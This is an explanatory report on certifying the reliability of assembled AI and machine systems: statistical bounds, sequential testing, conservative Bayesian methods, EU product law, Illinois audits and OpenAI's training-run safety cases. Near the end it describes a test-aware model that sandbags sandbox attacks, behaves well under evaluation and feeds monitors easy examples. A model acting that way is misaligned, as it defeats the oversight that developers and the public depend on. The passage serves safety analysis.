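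This model, fitted to the three-component example, predicts that all three components succeed on 39.2% of tasks. The distribution with the lowest reliability has exactly the same single and pair rates, but under it all three succeed on only 33.0% of tasks, so no check based on those rates could reveal that the model is wrong.

More data then makes the error worse. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst repeatedly resamples the data and refits the model, then reports a value near the low end of the results as the floor. With more tests, the results cluster more tightly around 39.2%, and the floor rises above the true value of 33.0%.

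Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with 200 sets of tests at each sample size. The tests came from the distribution with the lowest reliability in the adversarial case and from the Gaussian model itself in the control. The table gives the share of floors at or below the true reliability. That share should be about 95%.

| Tests per set | Adversarial case | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
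| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The lower bound from linear programming was valid in all 1,600 sets. In an earlier version of the preprint, the researchers reported the same collapse from a simulation in which the model was correct. That design can't produce the effect, and they disclose and correct the mistake.

The simulation shows that a model can fail without warning, but it uses the most damaging distribution that fits the pair data. Real systems may be much closer to the model. For the four agents, the pair rates limited the success rate in the tests to between 0.5077 and 0.5565, so a model that matched those rates could have overstated it by at most about 2 percentage points. An analyst can calculate this range before deciding how much the choice of model matters.

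### Stopping a test at any time

The certificates described so far require testers to fix the number of trials in advance. A team that checks its results every day and stops as soon as they look good will certify too many bad systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a betting-based method that uses results from the complete system.

Suppose the team wants to show that the system succeeds more than 80% of the time. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on success before every mission, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly 80%. After each mission, the gambler's money is multiplied by

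1 + λ(y − p₀)

where p₀ is 0.8, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may use earlier results to choose λ, which must be at least 0 and less than 1/p₀. If the chance of success never exceeds 80%, these bets do not make money on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The team can therefore look at the results after every mission and issue a certificate at 95% confidence as soon as the total reaches 20.

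With λ at 0.625, each success multiplies the money by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The team needs 26 successes in a row, compared with 14 in a test of fixed length, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes required. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would typically qualify after about 40 missions, or about 165 if λ were 0.125. A bet that is too large can be worse than one that is too small, because one failure may wipe out nearly all the money.

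Bhardwaj and colleagues report results from 8,000 simulated streams of 500 missions each, with a true success rate of exactly 80%. For each of six bet sizes, the method issued a false certificate in at most 4.7% of streams. The average time to certification ranged from 15 to 404 missions, depending on the bet size. Every certificate in these streams was false, so those times do not measure how quickly a good system would qualify.

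The method allows missions to be dependent, but the 5% limit applies to a system whose chance of success on each mission is at most p₀ given all earlier results. An average success rate of p₀ is not enough. Suppose half of all installations have a hidden fault that makes every mission fail and the other half never fail, so the average success rate is 50%. If the team tests one installation with p₀ = 50% and λ = 1, a good installation reaches 20 units after eight missions, so the team has a 50% chance of issuing a certificate. That certificate would be correct for the installation tested, but it would not be valid for the product as a whole.

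A certificate of this kind also remains in force whatever happens later. In one check, the researchers' software kept a certificate through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate shows only that the chance of success was above the limit on at least one mission. Using it to predict future missions requires assuming that the system and its tasks stay the same.

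### Starting from a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference uses a different kind of partial information, assessors' existing beliefs about the complete system. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a full prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, but assessors can rarely justify that much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal". They then use whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

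Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below a goal ε. The assessor wants to be able to claim, with probability c, that the rate is at or below a less demanding limit p. If no failures occur, the number of trials required is approximately

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

In the paper's example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that an automated car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the engineering goal is a rate a hundred times lower than theirs. The formula requires 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets that goal, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior belief, gave 275 million.

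Component certificates can help justify the prior belief in such a calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's simple, verified safety subsystem could provide much of the initial confidence, and road tests of the whole car would then add to it. But no amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

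The method also requires much more testing after a failure. For a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, one death during testing raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The requirements differ because, under the stated belief, a car that meets the goal could be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever cause a death, so a single death is strong evidence that the car did not meet the goal.

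These figures assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a minimum level, further successes eventually reduce confidence in the system. This is plausibly because a long run of successes also suggests that the tests resemble one another, so each new one adds little evidence.

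Test records can also leave out how a component failed. A car's safety monitor may fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously. Assessors can avoid this problem by recording the type of each failure from the start.

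### What a joint certificate covers

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components in the tests. A certificate for four agents on retail and financial missions doesn't apply to the same agents writing software, or to the same missions after one agent's model has been updated. Replacing the fixed program that counts the agents' votes with a language model also changes the arrangement, and the new model may make the same mistakes as the agents.

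The Tier 0 and Tier 1 bounds also require missions that are independent of each other. The researchers checked for dependence between successive missions and found little. At most, it had the same effect as dividing the number of missions by 1.15. Dividing by 1.5 instead would lower the four-agent floor from 0.4116 to 0.3847. But they ran the campaign within about four hours on one day, so the check could not detect changes over weeks or months.

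Nobody has measured how quickly a certificate for language-model agents becomes out of date. For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles an updated version must drive, given the old version's record. Suppose version A of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's because the calculation for A started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the assessor's only stated belief about B is that it is probably no worse than A.

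## European product law and frontier AI audits: who answers for the assembled system

A joint test requires someone who has access to all the components and a reason to run them together. Under European machinery law, whoever assembles the machine is responsible for the whole, even if every part has its own approval.

Suppose a factory links a conveyor, a press and a wrapping machine into one production cell. Each carries the CE marking, its manufacturer's declaration that it meets the applicable EU requirements. On its own, the press moved only while its operator held down two buttons, which kept both hands out of it. In the cell, a signal from the conveyor starts the press, so it could start while a worker clearing a jam has a hand inside. None of the three manufacturers assessed this hazard, because it didn't exist until the factory connected the machines.

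### Several machines become one

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole are legally a new machine. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The factory, or an integrator that supplies the cell under its own name, must therefore assess the cell, prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and put a CE marking on the cell as a whole. By signing, it takes responsibility for the cell's compliance. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027, as Cegate's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Aircraft and cars have their own approval rules.

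Under the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which has a similar definition, a group of machines is an assembly only if the machines serve a common function, share a control system, and are linked so that the operation of each directly affects the others. Whoever builds the assembly must examine the interfaces and any hazards that the suppliers' declarations leave out.

A bare robot arm is "partly completed machinery" because it cannot perform a specific task until someone adds a gripper and a program. If the factory also buys one, the arm's maker supplies different documents.

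| | Complete machine | Partly completed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | All that apply | Those relevant to the unfinished machine |
| Declaration | Of conformity | Of incorporation |
| Instructions | For use | For assembly |
| CE marking | Yes | No |

The assembly instructions work somewhat like an assume-guarantee contract, since the arm is safe only if the integrator installs it as described. But the documents do not have to include a failure probability. The maker keeps the technical documentation for at least ten years and must show it to national authorities on a reasoned request, but the integrator has no right to see it. The integrator therefore receives a statement of compliance, which is not enough to calculate even the sum bound for a chain, and has to negotiate for any further evidence.

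Usually nobody outside the company checks the integrator's work before the cell starts up. Only certain listed categories of machinery require a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products. For other listed categories, manufacturers may assess their own work if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For everything else, manufacturers normally assess their own work.

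Another company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine becomes its manufacturer and must assess it again. A change is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain physical or protective measures, such as a new guard that involves altering the safety control system. When the machine is part of a cell, the company may limit the new assessment to that machine if a risk assessment demonstrates that the change does not affect the safety of the others.

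The legal definition of a substantial modification covers far fewer changes than would statistically justify repeating a test. A software update that starts the press slightly earlier could invalidate the failure rate measured in earlier tests, but it might not be a substantial modification if it doesn't require a new guard.

### A probability for each safety function

The Regulation's articles set no maximum probability of harm for a component or a cell. The nearest thing to a system-level figure comes from engineering standards such as ISO 13849-1, which machine builders widely use for control systems. That standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures for each safety function, such as stopping the press when someone opens a gate. At level d, the second most demanding of five levels, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours.

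A safety function is usually a chain, so engineers add the failure rates of its parts. If the gate sensor fails dangerously 3 times in 10 million hours, the safety controller once and the stop circuit twice, the function fails dangerously at most 6 times in 10 million hours, which is within the limit of 10. This guarantee holds for the assembled function even if the parts don't fail independently, but it doesn't cover the whole cell. If the cell has ten such functions, each at its limit, the sum bound allows a dangerous failure somewhere in the cell about once every 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running.

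For functions with two channels, the standard requires designers to protect against common-cause failures but not to measure how often both channels fail together. Designers score points for precautions such as separating cables and using different technologies, and need at least 65 out of 100.

The hourly figures also cover only equipment failures. If a neural network works exactly as designed but fails to recognise a hand in a dark glove, the figures don't include that error.

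### Adding an AI safety component

Suppose the factory adds a camera whose neural network stops the press when it detects a hand. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies such a system as high-risk if it is either a product or a safety component of one, and that product is covered by certain EU product laws and requires third-party assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies what counts as a safety component. The camera counts because its purpose is to prevent injury, but software that schedules the wrapping machine only to save energy does not count unless its failure would endanger someone.

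Safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning always need assessment by a notified body. It could be disputed whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. When a manufacturer builds such a system into its machine and doesn't sell it separately, the notified body assesses only the AI system. The integrator still assesses the cell as a whole, including whether the press can stop in time after the camera detects a hand.

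The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as an exclusion from the Act's technical obligations. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises this decision because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards used to perform, and its failure can kill workers. The Omnibus requires the new rules to give a consistent level of protection, so whether workers are less protected depends largely on what the Commission writes.

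The Commission must carry over the Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, accuracy and quality management, but these do not include Article 25, which requires suppliers of AI components to help the companies that build them into products. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the maker of a production cell will have to get that help by contract.

### What suppliers owe under Article 25

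The AI Act continues to apply more directly to other products, including medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, although EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commission may limit its requirements where product law already has similar ones. If a lift uses a camera to keep its doors from closing on passengers, its manufacturer follows the usual assessment procedure for lifts, which also covers the AI requirements. If the manufacturer sells the camera system with the lift under its own name, it is legally the AI system's provider, even if another company trained the network.

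The provider and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

Other companies can also become providers under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. This happens to anyone who puts their name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the Omnibus, breaches of the duties to cooperate can also lead to fines.

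A list of failure modes could show that glare makes both the door camera and a second optical sensor fail. With access for testing, the lift maker could run both sensors on the same passengers and count how often they fail together. But the Act does not explicitly require such a joint test, so a supplier could offer good evidence about its network alone.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes from continued learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance. But even a planned update can make a measured error rate out of date.

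| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for specifying where product law can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses of AI |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products such as lifts, and the machinery law's own AI requirements must apply |

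Not every older system has to comply by these dates. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling identical units without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design.

### Whether the AI Act requires a probability

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't set a probability for the assembled product. Providers must judge the remaining risk acceptable, test their AI systems against thresholds they define beforehand, including probabilistic ones, and state accuracy levels in the instructions.

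A lift maker could therefore set a maximum rate at which the camera misses passengers, test the camera against it, and comply without calculating how often the doors injure someone. That calculation would also need the failure rates of the door motor and the second sensor, and the rate at which both sensors miss the same passenger. The Act mentions redundancy as a way to make a system robust, but sets no test for whether the backup fails independently.

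Official standards could fill in some of these details. The high-risk rules were postponed in large part because those standards were late. Machinery manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. A standard that specified only the camera's error rate would still leave the manufacturer to do the calculation for the whole lift.

### General-purpose models inside other systems

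A company that builds a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, into a product usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model. The AI Act therefore requires the developer to give the company documentation on the tasks the model is meant for, the systems it can go into, its architecture, its input and output formats, and the data behind it. The developer must provide enough information for the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, but the Act's list does not specifically include test results. Developers of the most capable models must document evaluation results for the EU's AI Office.

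The downstream company has to find out how the model behaves in its own product. If that product is a high-risk system, the company needs evidence about its users, instructions, tools and other software. A developer's test of a chatbot would be little help in estimating how often the same model sends a care robot into the wrong room.

The documentation may also fail to reach the company that assembles the system. Suppose two suppliers use the same language model, one to build a robot's planner and the other to build the program that checks its plans. Both suppliers receive the model's documentation, but no provision expressly obliges them to tell the robot's maker which model they used. Unless the maker asks, it could treat the checker as an independent safeguard even though the two components are likely to make the same mistakes.

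### Illinois audits the developer

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Senate Bill 315 applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits.

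The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer itself assesses catastrophic risks and publishes a summary before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also publish a framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's bill defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate such risks. The framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

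An audit of this kind can establish that a company carried out the tests it promised and didn't quietly weaken its procedures, which outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. But a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. The auditor does not have to calculate how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and a clean report on the developer would not certify a robot that uses its model. Like development assurance for aircraft software, such an audit does not provide a failure rate.

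### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea at an earlier stage, during training. OpenAI believes developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

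The object is therefore a training run. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They have three main parts:

- Alignment training: developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
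- Containment: developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run, and also test any service the model could reach.
- Monitoring: a live system should detect dangerous actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should store records where nobody can alter them.

These safeguards are meant to back each other up, so separate evidence for each shows only that all three fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails. Joint failures are plausible because the skills that help a model break out of a sandbox may also help it deceive a monitor. A model that recognises tests could make all three safeguards look better than they are. It might behave well in alignment tests, hold back when asked to attack the sandbox, and give the monitor easy examples to catch. OpenAI's advice to track test recognition is relevant to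 the whole argument, although the guidelines place it under alignment.

In a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes four layers of protection and says it evaluates at each stage whether they are sufficient together. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests the assembled containment system, including the kind of hidden connection that agents used in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The post gives no probability of joint failure, and no law requires OpenAI to show an outside assessor how the layers combine.

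### Approving the parts or the whole

Component approval has strong practical advantages. A robot arm may go into thousands of different cells, and its maker can study wear, software faults and stopping distances once for all of them. The maker also knows the design far better than a factory that buys one arm. If every integrator had to repeat this work, small firms would probably do it badly or stop building new cells. The argument is even stronger for a language model, because few companies that use one could examine its training or afford to test it thoroughly.

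But the argument for reusing component approvals is weakest where the parts connect. A robot arm's maker can measure how fast it stops, but only the integrator knows where the factory has put the safety gate. Approving the whole system also makes someone answerable to an injured worker or a regulator for the result, when each supplier might otherwise point to its own valid approval.

Whole-system approval is expensive for one-off products, and assessing a system doesn't necessarily mean measuring its reliability. A factory that builds a single cell can't easily run 3,000 realistic emergencies to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It has to rely on suppliers' evidence for most of the calculation and use its own limited tests to check the interfaces.

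EU machinery law makes sensible use of both kinds of approval, but it gives the integrator responsibility without access to the suppliers' technical files. Full disclosure could expose trade secrets, and most integrators would struggle to review a network's source code. It would often be enough for suppliers to disclose a component's test conditions, its known failure modes, and the power supplies, software libraries and AI models it depends on. The integrator could then look for shared causes of failure before paying for joint tests.
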